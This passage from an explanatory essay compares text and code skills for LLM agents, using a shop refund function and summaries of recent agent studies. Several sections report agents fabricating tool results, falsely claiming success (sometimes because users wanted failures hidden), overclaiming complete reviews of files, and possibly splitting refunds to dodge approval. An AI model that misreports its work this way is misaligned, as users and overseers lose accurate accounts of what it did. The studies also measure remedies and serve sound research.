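The check before the call compares the arguments with a schema, a machine-readable list of the function's parameters, their types and any limits on their values. Without this check, Python would raise an error on "lots" only when it reached `amount > LIMIT`, after the customer had gone through the identity check. The "lots" example comes from *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), which sorts bad calls by where software can detect them. A schema check catches invented function names, missing or made-up arguments, and values of the wrong type, but not arguments intended for one function that also fit another.

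Developers can also prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, in which software stops the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. This does little to prevent wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change how many were correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

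Malformed calls are fairly easy to repair, because the error message describes the problem. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote and revised programs for simulated robots. Before scoring a program, the harness ran it once and sent any programming errors back to the agent. About 3% of these trial runs crashed, mostly because of wrong types, programs that wouldn't load and bad tool arguments. The agents repaired 88% of the crashes.

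### How often agents pass wrong arguments

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports five kinds of failure in an agent's tool calls. The agent left out needed information, added restrictions nobody had asked for, invented parameter names, broke the documented format, or passed values that didn't match the task. A schema would catch the invented names, most of the format errors and some of the omissions, but not the mismatched values.

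They then altered the inputs to see what caused each kind. When they deleted one needed value from the user's request, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed a mismatched value in about 58% of cases. The figure was about 19% when they changed only the style of the field names in tool results, so part of the 58% probably wasn't caused by the deletion. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a very old model, but users often leave out needed values. The model ought to ask for the missing value. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier work, models tend to invent a plausible one instead. If a customer asks for "my money back for the kettle" without giving an order number, the agent could pick an order itself and refund the wrong one.

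*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how one wrong value in a tool call affects an agent's error rate. Seven models answered questions using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In half of the runs, software intercepted the agent's first call and changed one value to another valid one, such as London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. In the pairs where the altered run's calls all passed validation, the rates were 26.3% and 71.0%.

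The agents could have noticed that the result didn't fit the question and called again, but they rarely did. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never made the call with the correct value. An agent may find its own mistakes even harder to notice, because the call then matches what it meant to send.

Wrong values were uncommon when nobody planted them. GPT-4.1-mini made the required calls in 73.5% of its unaltered runs and got all the values right in 72.5%. The questions were simple, though, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompt also left out the tools' parameter lists, which caused many malformed calls. At least one call failed validation in 79 of GPT-4o-mini's 175 altered runs.

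### Parameters and the decisions they leave open

The more a function accepts, the less a reader can learn from its code about what a call will do. A function called `refund_latest_order()` could take no arguments, look up the logged-in customer's most recent purchase and refund it in full. The model would decide only whether to call it. By contrast, `run_command(command)` passes any text to the computer's command line. Python runs the function as written every time, but a reader can't tell from its code whether the agent will look up an order or delete the whole order database.

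One rough measure is the number of different calls that a function allows. If it has $k$ parameters and parameter $i$ can take $m_i$ values, that number is

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{k} m_i.$$

With no parameters, $N = 1$. A refund function that accepts one of a customer's three orders and one of four reasons allows 12 calls. A 20-character command using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard allows about $3.6 \times 10^{39}$. $N$ overstates the real uncertainty, because nearly all of those commands are gibberish and a customer with a single order leaves the model one sensible choice. But it does show how quickly a general parameter moves decisions from the program to the model.

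The `amount` parameter in `refund_order`, for example, leaves the model to decide whether a refund includes the delivery charge, which the shop could have settled in the code. It also weakens the approval rule. A refund of 300 dollars needs approval, but two calls for 150 dollars each do not, because the function checks only the current call's amount against the limit. A careful reader could spot this loophole but could not predict whether an agent would use it.

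Sometimes a skill's parameters contain the hardest part of the job. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, describe a task in which the agent had to put medical lab results into consistent units. The skill that best matched the topic was a unit converter, which needed to be told the source and target units. The agent still had to work out which values were in the wrong unit. A lower-ranked skill for cleaning clinical data included reference ranges that helped with this. (Web skills have a similar gap if they take the identifier of a button as an argument, since the agent has to find the right button first.)

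General parameters also have the advantage of flexibility. In the tests by Mak and colleagues, agents with a command line did much better than agents that called tools one at a time. A shop that handles the same eight steps every day needs that flexibility less.

### Clear errors and silent failures

If all three payment requests time out, `refund_order` stops with the error "no answer from payments". The agent can see from the error that something went wrong, though it may not know whether the customer received the money.

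A code skill can fail and still report success. `refund_order` ignores whatever `issue_refund` returns, so if the payment system returns "card closed" instead of raising an error, the function still writes the log, notifies the customer and returns "refunded". The model can't tell from that result that the payment failed. A result can also be clear but wrong, as when CodeHack's ranged-combat skill returned without acting because it didn't detect the agent's javelin.

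*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested how much a clear error message helps an agent respond honestly when a tool fails. The agent had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value anyway, including a garbled one passed on without a warning, or if it gave a false reason for refusing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its replies were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and the three other models in the study got a smaller set of tests.

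Newer models can misreport even a clear error if the user pushes them. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and asked for a reply. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed a success it had no evidence for in 34.0% of its replies, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25.0%. The three larger models made these claims mostly when the user forced a choice between answers or wanted the failure hidden. False claims were close to zero when the request was neutral. A customer who writes "Just tell me yes or no, is my refund on its way?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what happened.

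Both groups found a simple remedy. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write either "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, and false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8% across the six models. The drops are large, but every tool call in both tests failed, so an agent that always reported failure would never have made a false claim. The tests therefore don't measure how often the new instructions would lead an agent to deny a refund that had gone through.

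### Partial success and missing output

Suppose the payment succeeds but the log is unavailable, so `write_log` raises an error. The agent sees that `refund_order` failed and calls it again. The function doesn't check for an earlier refund, so the customer gets 190 dollars twice. Retrying is reasonable, since the error doesn't indicate that the money has already gone out.

A result can also be true but leave out a condition that matters. In one of Chen, Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to insert a USB-C plug. The feedback showed the plug seated in the socket, yet the attempt scored zero because the robot was still holding the plug. After the researchers added the full success condition to the instructions, the next four training attempts succeeded.

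An agent can misread a long result if the harness cuts it short. If `find_order` returned a customer's entire history and the harness kept only the first 20 orders, the agent might wrongly conclude that the customer never bought a coffee machine. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, only 3.5% of replies to cut-off results were dishonest, but those results stopped before the value the agent needed, so the gap was easy to see. A list that ends neatly after 20 orders seems more dangerous because it looks complete.

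### What the agent tells the user

An agent can misreport a correct result. For example, `refund_order` might return "declined: outside the 30-day window", and the agent might tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false reports of success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. In one case, an airline agent said it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Advani identified these cases from the wording of the last message and the final state of the database, so they may include some agents that truthfully reported taking the wrong action.

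False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could also check the outcome. Asking another model to read the conversation for false claims was much less useful than letting the user check the outcome. No model judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

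Some agents report results without having run anything. Gurram found this in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the harness, which let the model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer before running the call. Changing the harness could fix much of the problem without a better model.

The most recent agents still overstate what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the models' contexts. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though seeing one line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the files the agent had skipped.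 Claude Fable 5 looked at every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 39.

Agents that made the false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. No tool had failed in these runs, and each agent had the record of which files it had opened in its own context. A shop that wants to know whether an agent checked the purchase date should look at the record of its calls rather than its summary.

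### Feedback from each skill

How much an agent can learn from a failure depends on what its skills return. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this on five robot tasks with Claude Opus 5. The agent wrote a program using a library of general skills, a simulator ran it, and the agent used a report on the run to revise it, up to five times. Each version of the experiment started from the same first programs but used a different report, which covered the attempt as a whole, each robot motion, or each skill-level step of the program, including the values it returned. The researchers then scored the programs on layouts the agent hadn't seen.

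| Task | First program | Feedback per episode | Feedback per motion | Feedback per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrench hanging | 0% | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Syringe packing | 0% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Gear meshing | 0% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| USB-C insertion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Cable routing | 17% | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| All five tasks | 3% | 25% | 36% | 52% |

In the wrench task, the robot had to hang a wrench by its ring on a hook. With one report per episode, the agent saw that the wrench had missed the hook. It attributed the miss to the final reaching movement and kept rewriting that part, and success reached 7%. The error came earlier, when the program got the ring's position wrong. Reports on each skill included the values that the perception step returned, so the agent could find the error, and success rose to 90%. Reports on each motion omitted perception because nothing moves during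 that step.

Syringe packing showed the opposite pattern, with 90% for the shortest reports and 50% for reports on each skill. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that a syringe lying across the container's opening makes the problem obvious. This explains why a short report was enough, but not why a more detailed one did so much worse. The scores are also fairly noisy. In gear meshing and USB-C insertion, a program usually solved every layout or none, so a single program could account for a 10-point gap.

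The form of the feedback mattered as well as the amount. The overall success rate was 30% with reports that gave positions in room coordinates and 40% with reports that gave them relative to the objects, although both kinds had the same median length. The researchers describe the two as different views of the same scene, but the room-coordinate reports also left out the objects' orientations, so some of the gain may come from extra information.

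This is a reason for a code skill not to return too little. Like a report on a whole episode, the word "refunded" leaves out the individual steps, so if a customer complains, neither the agent nor the shop can tell from it which order the function found or how much it paid. The written skill has an advantage because the agent sees the result of every call and could notice a "card closed" message that the function ignores.

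### Narrower parameters and clearer results

The shop could fix several of these problems by rewriting the function:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, reason):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if payments.total_refunded(order.id) > 0:
        return {"status": "already refunded", "item": order.item}

    # identity, date and approval checks as before,
    # using order.total as the amount

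    try:
        issue_refund(order, order.total)
    except RuntimeError:
        pass    # the next line finds out what was paid
    paid = payments.total_refunded(order.id)
    if paid != order.total:
        return {"status": "needs a person",
                "item": order.item, "paid": paid}
    write_log(order, paid, reason)
    notify_customer(order, paid)
    return {"status": "refunded", "item": order.item, "paid": paid}
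```

The function now takes the refund amount from the order, so the agent can't mistype it or split a large refund into two small ones. However, the function can no longer make partial refunds. If the agent calls it again after a failed log entry, it returns "already refunded" instead of paying again. The function also checks the payment system for the amount paid, so "refunded" is no longer based on the assumption that the payment worked.

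The agent can still pass the toaster's order number. The result would now name the toaster, but only after the shop had paid. A separate function would catch the mistake in time by showing the customer the item and asking for confirmation.

Named results such as "needs a person" make the next step easier to plan. The robot skills in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' library have such named exits. For example, a grasping skill can exit because an object is too wide for the hand, and the program can then switch to another method. In their instructions for repairing programs, they also warn against hiding errors: "a swallowed error becomes a silent wrong answer". The `except` line above would hide errors in this way without the check that follows it. They didn't compare skills with and without named exits, so their results can't show how much the exits help.

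Cheng and colleagues offer more general advice in 17 practices for skill authors, several of which concern arguments and results. Authors should document each script's required arguments, input formats and expected outputs, and define what the values mean, including their units and how to treat missing ones. They should state what to check in the final result and which later changes require a new check. They should also explain how to recover from likely failures, what must change before a retry, and when to stop. For refunds, a good retry rule would be to look up what the customer has already received before paying again.

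The evidence for the practices comes from comparing published skills. On 23 tasks, the researchers ran agents with the benchmark's own skill, with each of five alternatives from public marketplaces, and with no skill. They began with ten comparisons in which agents passed all three runs with one skill and failed all three with another. Claude Opus 4.6 read the skills and the records of the runs and proposed patterns, and two of the researchers checked these against the evidence and looked at further cases. The researchers did not test any practice by adding it alone to a skill and measuring the difference. The skills differed in many ways at once, so the practices are still hypotheses, though sensible ones, as Cheng and colleagues largely acknowledge.

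The researchers tested their advice on choosing skills more directly, though on a small scale. They ranked the same marketplace skills by how many of a task's required operations each one supported, instead of by overall relevance. The pass rate with the top-ranked skill rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points in three combinations of model and harness. With 23 tasks and three runs of each, that is three or four more passes out of 69. They also developed the method after seeing results on these tasks.

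A larger experiment supports saving intermediate results. On 41 tasks with at least three skills each, the researchers gave agents the same skills but varied the instructions for organizing them. Instructions that named the files to pass from one skill to the next raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points over no organizing instructions. In one task, an agent had to read receipts and put the dates and totals in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all nine runs under the other three sets of instructions, but passed all three runs in which it had to save the text of each receipt first. In one of those three, it compared the extracted totals with the saved text, corrected them and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

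Skills can also make recovery harder by steering an agent toward one method. The benchmark's skills raised the average pass rate for all nine combinations of model and harness, but on 32 of 87 tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others. In an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without skills. With skills that favored integer programming, an exact but demanding method, it ran out of time in all three. In one run with the same skills, GPT-5.5's solver also stopped, but GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method that the task allowed, checked the final files and passed.

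An author could write that kind of fallback into either format. In SKILL.md it might be one more line: "If the payment tool gives no answer, look up the refund before trying again." The agent would have to remember that line when the payment timed out, whereas the new `refund_order` looks up the refund every time.

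## Experiments that compare text skills with code skills

An author can put a retry rule into SKILL.md as a sentence or into `refund_order` as a branch. To measure the effect of the format, an experiment has to give agents the same procedure in both formats and change as little else as possible. Researchers who build web agents have come closer to this than the CodeHack study did, starting with two systems from Carnegie Mellon University.

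The older system, AWM, stores its skills as text. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent work through a series of tasks on a website while a model judged each attempt. If the attempt succeeded, a model picked out the routines that looked reusable and replaced details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders such as "{product-name}". Each routine has a description and a list of steps, each with a note about the page, some reasoning and an action. The routines then go into the agent's context for later tasks.

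The actions in these routines look like code, for example `CLICK({submit-id})`. The researchers also tried rewriting them in English ("CLICK the submit button"). On Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, GPT-4 got 45.1% of steps right with the code-like version and 45.4% with the English version. It got 4.8% of whole tasks right with the code-like version and 3.6% with the English version. So whether the actions look like code or prose seems to matter little when an agent only reads a skill.

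They also turned the routines into functions that the agent could call. This raised step accuracy slightly, to 46.4%, but the agent called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks. One problem was that the functions ran a fixed sequence of steps. When a user types "New York", many booking sites open a list of nearby airports to choose from, but the function for booking flights ran to the end without checking the list.

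### How ASI builds and tests a function

A year later, in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) stored skills mainly as callable functions. Their method, agent skill induction (ASI), turns a successful run into Python functions and tests them before adding them to the agent's actions.

Suppose a shop's manager asks how many reviews mention the word "satisfied". The agent clicks "Marketing" and "All Reviews", types the word into a search box, clicks "Search", and reports that there are two. ASI then does the following:

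1. A model judges whether the run succeeded, and ASI discards it if not. ASI also removes steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's reasoning to about a sentence per step.
2. A model writes short functions that cover parts of the run. Here `open_marketing_reviews()` makes the first two clicks, and `search_reviews` takes a search term and the identifiers of the box and the button.
3. The model rewrites the run so that it calls the new functions wherever possible.
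4. ASI cuts off any primitive actions after the last function call. Without this cut, the rewritten run would end by sending the answer "2", which the agent found the first time, and it would pass even if the functions did nothing.
5. ASI executes the shortened run on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there.

The functions enter the library on three conditions. The judge must accept the finished run as a solution, the run must have called at least one new function, and every function call must have changed something in the environment. Functions that the run didn't call don't enter the library.

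This is a stricter test than Voyager's, which only required the original program to work once. It still covers a single task, and the judge is a model without an answer key.

### ASI and AWM on WebArena

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared the two methods on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website. All the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

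| Tasks | No skills | Text skills (AWM) | Code skills (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Shopping | 32.6% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Shop administration | 36.8% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Forum | 36.8% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| Software development | 26.1% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Maps | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| Several sites at once | 20.8% | 18.8% | 20.8% |

The paper's abstract reports gains from code of 23.5% over no skills and 11.3% over text. These are relative gains ($40.4/32.7 \approx 1.235$ and $40.4/36.3 \approx 1.113$). The absolute gains are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points, and 4.1 points is about 33 of the 812 tasks. The researchers tested the results of two smaller experiments for statistical significance, but not the results of this one.

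One of those smaller experiments used longer tasks, such as adding five different products to a cart. The score was the share of checkpoints that the agent reached. Averaged over five sites, it was 41% with no skills, 59% with text skills and 80% with code skills. The difference between code and text was significant ($p = 0.02$).

In one of these tasks, the agent had to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses. Without skills, it used all 50 of its steps and didn't finish. With text skills, it finished in 27 steps. With code skills, it finished in four, because one function opened the address page and another filled it in. A function call counts as one step however many clicks it makes, so part of the reduction comes from how steps are counted. Even so, an observer trying to predict the agent's choices would have had four to predict instead of 27.

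The other small experiment took skills learned on WebArena's copies to real websites, with ten requests for each:

| Website | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (shopping) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit (forum) | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

Some functions carried over to Target, such as product search, which the agent could use right away. Its function for sorting products didn't work there because it chooses from a drop-down menu, and Target puts the sorting options in a sidebar. Agents usually noticed such mismatches and rarely tried to call those functions. Someone who had read the sorting function and seen Target's page could have predicted that it wouldn't work, but not what the agent would do instead.

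Text skills did better than code skills on Google Maps. Code skills did better across all three sites combined, but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.17$), even though the researchers call it significant in the caption of their results table. The reduction in steps was significant ($p = 0.04$).

### Testing a skill and making it callable

ASI differs from AWM mainly in that it tests its skills and the agent can call them. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues used the shopping site's 187 tasks to try to separate the effects of these two differences. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages.

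| What the agent had | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text in its context | 32.6% | 61 |
| Tested programs in its context, not callable | 36.4% | 68 |
| Tested programs rewritten as text, in its context | 39.0% | 73 |
| Tested programs as callable actions | 40.1% | 75 |

Of the full 7.5-point gain, 6.4 points came before the skills were callable. Making them callable added two tasks. Rewriting the programs as text added five tasks, apparently because agents often tried to call programs they saw in their context, and the calls failed.

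So much of what looks like an advantage of code may really be an advantage of testing. Code makes testing easy, since software can run a function and check what happens, but the skill that comes out of the test can be prose. It is also possible to test a written skill by giving it to an agent that hasn't seen the task. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) describes a system that keeps a skill package only if a fresh agent can reproduce the solution from it. (That system also makes agents save scripts, and all 77 of the packages it kept contain some code, so it says little about pure prose.)

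In the shopping experiment, the untested text skills and the tested programs differed in more than testing, which weakens the comparison. The text skills tended to contain redundant steps and details left over from the original task, such as a search for gaming accessories, and to combine two jobs in one skill. The agent also had less to read in the tested versions, because ASI's programs passed testing on only 15.6% of turns, while AWM added new skills on 31.4%.

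The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The researchers describe the gain from untested text to tested programs as 4.2 points, but their table shows 3.8. Untested text scores 32.6% in this comparison, the same as no skills, while AWM scores 34.8% on the same site in the main results. If 34.8% is the right starting point, the full gain shrinks to 5.3 points, and 4.2 of those still came before the skills were callable. The conclusion still holds, but it rests on a handful of tasks on one website.

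The experiment did not include a group of agents with untested callable programs. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did, using GPT-5 on a cleaned-up set of 154 WebArena tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 69.5% of the tasks with tested callable skills, 59.7% with no skills, and 55.2% with untested callable skills.

### The same skill, called or read

WebXSkill also allows a cleaner comparison of the two formats, because each of its skills contains both a sequence of browser actions and a written note for every step. The agent can either call the skill and have software carry out the sequence, or read the skill as instructions and perform each action itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried both methods with four models. They also tried both with three of those models on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

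| Model | WebArena, called | WebArena, read | WebVoyager, called | WebVoyager, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.1% | 57.8% | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.7% | 53.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.2% | 49.4% | 71.9% | 84.9% |

GPT-5's lead on WebArena is a single task (107 against 106). The largest gap in the table is 13 points in favor of reading, for the smallest model. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in the runs that Qwen3.5-122B was worse at recovering when a call went wrong. An agent that performs the steps itself can change course partway through, whereas one that makes a call has to continue from whatever state the program left.

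Even after testing, only 77% of skill executions succeeded, far below the 98% in the refund illustration. The success rate ranged from 96% on the shopping site to 52% on the administration site. Many of the failures there were harmless, because the skill had already done its work and failed only on a last click meant to close a menu.

Models also didn't choose well between the formats. When GPT-5 could either call or read each skill, it called 97.1% of the time and scored 66.2%, a little below its result with either format alone. Qwen3.5-122B called 96.2% of the time, although it did better by reading, and its score fell to 42.2%, below the 45.5% it had scored with no skills.

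Text still mattered when code carried out the actions. The agent could see the notes in both versions, and when the researchers removed them from the callable skills, GPT-5's success rate fell from 69.5% to 60.4%, almost to its level with no skills. The notes also helped on unfamiliar sites. GPT-5 reached 85.1% on WebVoyager's live websites with skills from WebArena that it could only read, compared with 71.9% with no skills.

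Other comparisons also found small differences between prose and code. In *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), agents had a 99.3% success rate on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, when they could call their skills, and 97.0% when they read the same procedures as prose. In *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026), prose scored 33.3% on 258 difficult web tasks, code scored 31.0%, and a mixture of the two scored 38.4%.

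*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested skills drawn from an agent's past failures. On questions that require web searches, average accuracy was 31.2% with no skills, 20.5% with the skills as text in the prompt, and 51.0% with the skills as programs. The differences were much smaller on mathematics problems, where the same three conditions gave 34.2%, 32.8% and 35.9%.

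But the harness, not the agent, runs these programs whenever the agent proposes an action. Each program checks whether its condition holds and, if so, replaces the action or adds a warning to the context. For example, if the agent is about to give a final answer too early, a program can make it read a source instead. The experiment therefore compares advice that a model may ignore with code that it can't avoid, and this difference is bigger than the difference in format. The experiment also used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that may be unusually bad at following advice.

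This design helps readers predict the agent, a benefit the accuracy figures don't measure. The code specifies the condition that triggers each correction, so a reader knows when the harness will intervene, even without knowing what the agent will propose.

### Robot skills with the code removed

A robot arm needs exact positions and movements, which are much harder to put into words than a web agent's short list of actions, such as clicking and typing. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control an arm by writing programs. After an agent completes a task, their system, RoboSkill, has it save a skill with written guidance, the code it used and records of what happened. In September 2026 they reported the results of deleting the code from these skills and leaving the guidance.

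The test used ten simulated tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, with four starting layouts for each. The agents had learned the skills on a different layout. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in its first episode, before any reset, and the average time per trial.

| Model | No skill | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5%, 18.5 min | 90.0%, 21.1 min | 92.5%, 16.5 min |
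| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5%, 94.5 min | 15.0%, 67.1 min | 67.5%, 39.9 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0%, 34.8 min | 90.0%, 16.1 min | 90.0%, 13.0 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0%, 80.9 min | 70.0%, 32.1 min | 67.5%, 30.4 min |

Removing the code reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's successes in 40 trials from 27 to 6, fewer than the 11 it had with no skill. Opus 5 gained one success, Astra lost one, and Fable 5.1 had the same number. All four models took 2 to 27 minutes longer without the code. These times include failed trials, which an agent can end early by giving up, so they don't measure how quickly the agents succeeded.

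The researchers didn't expand the text to describe what the missing code had done, so the agents lost information along with the code. The result for Sol therefore doesn't show that code works better than text. Perhaps Astra and the Claude models could work out the missing details and Sol couldn't. Testing a version with the same details in English would have shown whether Sol needed the code itself or only the information in it.

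The agents also read the saved code and adapted it to the new layout. A person who had read the skill would know what code the agent started from but would have to guess the edits, much as they would have to guess the new script a CodeAct agent writes each time.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tests three frozen robot skills, each on 50 new layouts. With no model involved, the programs succeeded in 148 of 150 episodes. When a DeepSeek model read only the SKILL.md files and decided what to run, 147 episodes succeeded. The model made 200 decisions, all valid. It made one decision per episode for two of the skills and averaged two for the third, because a failed step led to the recovery procedure in the file. Someone who had read those files could have predicted nearly all of the model's decisions.

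### What repeated runs have measured

Almost all of these figures measure success or cost. No one tested whether a person who had read ASI's functions could predict what the agent would do, and its 40.4% success rate doesn't show this.

Running the same skill several times comes closer to testing how well it predicts what an agent does. In *Compile Away Uncertainty*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran repeated tests with SkillCompiler, which splits a skill into small operations. It turns an operation into a program if the inputs are explicit and software can check the result, and leaves the other operations to the model. The researchers kept the finished skills unchanged and had Gemini 3.8 Flash attempt each of 100 mathematics problems three times.

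The outcome changed between runs on 11% of the problems with SkillCompiler, compared with 32% with SkillOpt, the most accurate text-based method. Part of the reason is that SkillCompiler averaged only 0.45 model calls per problem, so the agent must have solved many problems without calling the model.

A low rate of change can also reflect consistent failure. With a skill that a person had written as text, outcomes changed on just 13% of problems, nearly as few as with SkillCompiler, but the agent got only 28.3% of its answers right. It follows that the agent failed all three times on at least 63 of the 87 problems whose outcomes didn't change.

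Yang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the agent's actions between runs, using a DeepSeek model on ALFWorld's household tasks. The paths were 81.3% similar on average, but exact repetition was only 44.8%, even though programs carried out 87% of the actions. Either the remaining choices were enough to change the agent's path, or the programs received different arguments.

The researchers then disabled the part of the system that supplies programs. Path similarity fell to 54.5%, and the outcome changed on 19.4% of tasks instead of 3.0%. Success also fell to 53.5%, far below the 79.6% that the agent reached with no skill. The change probably broke the system rather than turning it into a good written skill, which would make the result a poor comparison of code with prose.

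Packaging code doesn't guarantee steady results either. *Solve-and-Reproduce* reports that the reward changed between trials of the same package, in the same environment, on 20 of 85 tasks. Even when the code is predictable, an agent can make an unpredictable decision to change what it does. In a scheduling task, the package's solver passed when it ran on its own, but an agent ran it, kept working and replaced the solver's behavior with a repair that failed.

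*SIGIL* reports 100% adherence for compiled skills and 26–54% for SKILL.md files. Adherence is even more relevant to predicting what an agent will do, but it doesn't cover choices that the skill leaves open.

### A direct test of predictability

None of these experiments had a person read the skill and forecast the agent's behavior. A direct test would need such a forecast and repeated runs to check it against. The refund procedure would suit this test because the shop can list the events it cares about: an identity check, an approval, a payment, a log entry and a message.

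The text and code versions have to contain the same information. SKILL.md doesn't specify how to confirm a customer's identity, so the experimenters should add the method that `confirm_identity` uses to the text, then check both versions against the same set of cases. They should also run both through the same tests before the experiment, since ASI's results suggest that testing can matter more than format.

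Three groups of runs would be better than two. In the first, the agent reads the prose and acts on it; in the second, it reads the program but must carry out the steps itself; in the third, it calls the program. If forecasts are better when the agent reads the program than when it reads the prose, the benefit comes from the precision of code as a description. Any further improvement when the agent calls the program comes from the interpreter.

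Before any runs, the readers get the skill, the customer's message, the state of the shop's records, and the names of the model and harness. They write down the events they expect, in order, including whether the agent will use the skill. The experimenters then run each case many times from the same starting state and keep every run, including those in which the agent ignored the skill or failed.

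Experiments that compare text skills with code skills should record events in the shop's systems, not the agent's tool calls. If they recorded tool calls, a reader would have to predict one call for the code skill and eight or more for the text skill, and code would score better because there are fewer calls to predict.

Let $q_t(a)$ be the share of runs of case $t$ in which the sequence of events $a$ occurs, and let $\hat{a}_t$ be the sequence that a reader predicted. Over $N$ cases, the reader's accuracy is

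$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} q_t(\hat{a}_t) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max_a q_t(a).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of someone who always names the most common sequence. It measures how repeatable the agent's behavior is, and the experimenters can calculate it without any readers. It is the highest accuracy a reader can reach, though a reader's actual accuracy may be much lower. For example, if the agent gave store credit in every run, the right-hand side would be 1, but a reader who expected a payment would have an accuracy of 0.

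An exact sequence is hard to predict, so the readers should also give probabilities for single events, such as a payment without approval. The experimenters can score these with the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the reader's probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a reader who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A second group of readers should make the same forecasts without seeing the skill. Many people would guess that a refund agent checks the customer's identity, and they would often be right whether the skill was text or code. The difference in accuracy between the two groups shows how much reading the skill helps.

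The cases should include problems such as a payment that times out, an order that has moved to a new system, and a customer who was charged twice and complains after 45 days. Code would have an unfair advantage if everything worked as its author expected.

Three runs per case, as in Yang, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would be too few. If an agent departs from its usual behavior 10% of the time, the probability of seeing no departure in three runs is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. With 30 runs, the probability is about 0.04. Running each of 40 cases 30 times in each of three groups would take 3,600 runs.

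## What inspection and testing can show before a skill is used

Before letting an agent handle refunds, most shops would read the skill and try a few cases rather than run 3,600 trials. A single rule, that refunds above the limit need approval, is enough to compare what they could learn from each format.

### Checking the rule in code

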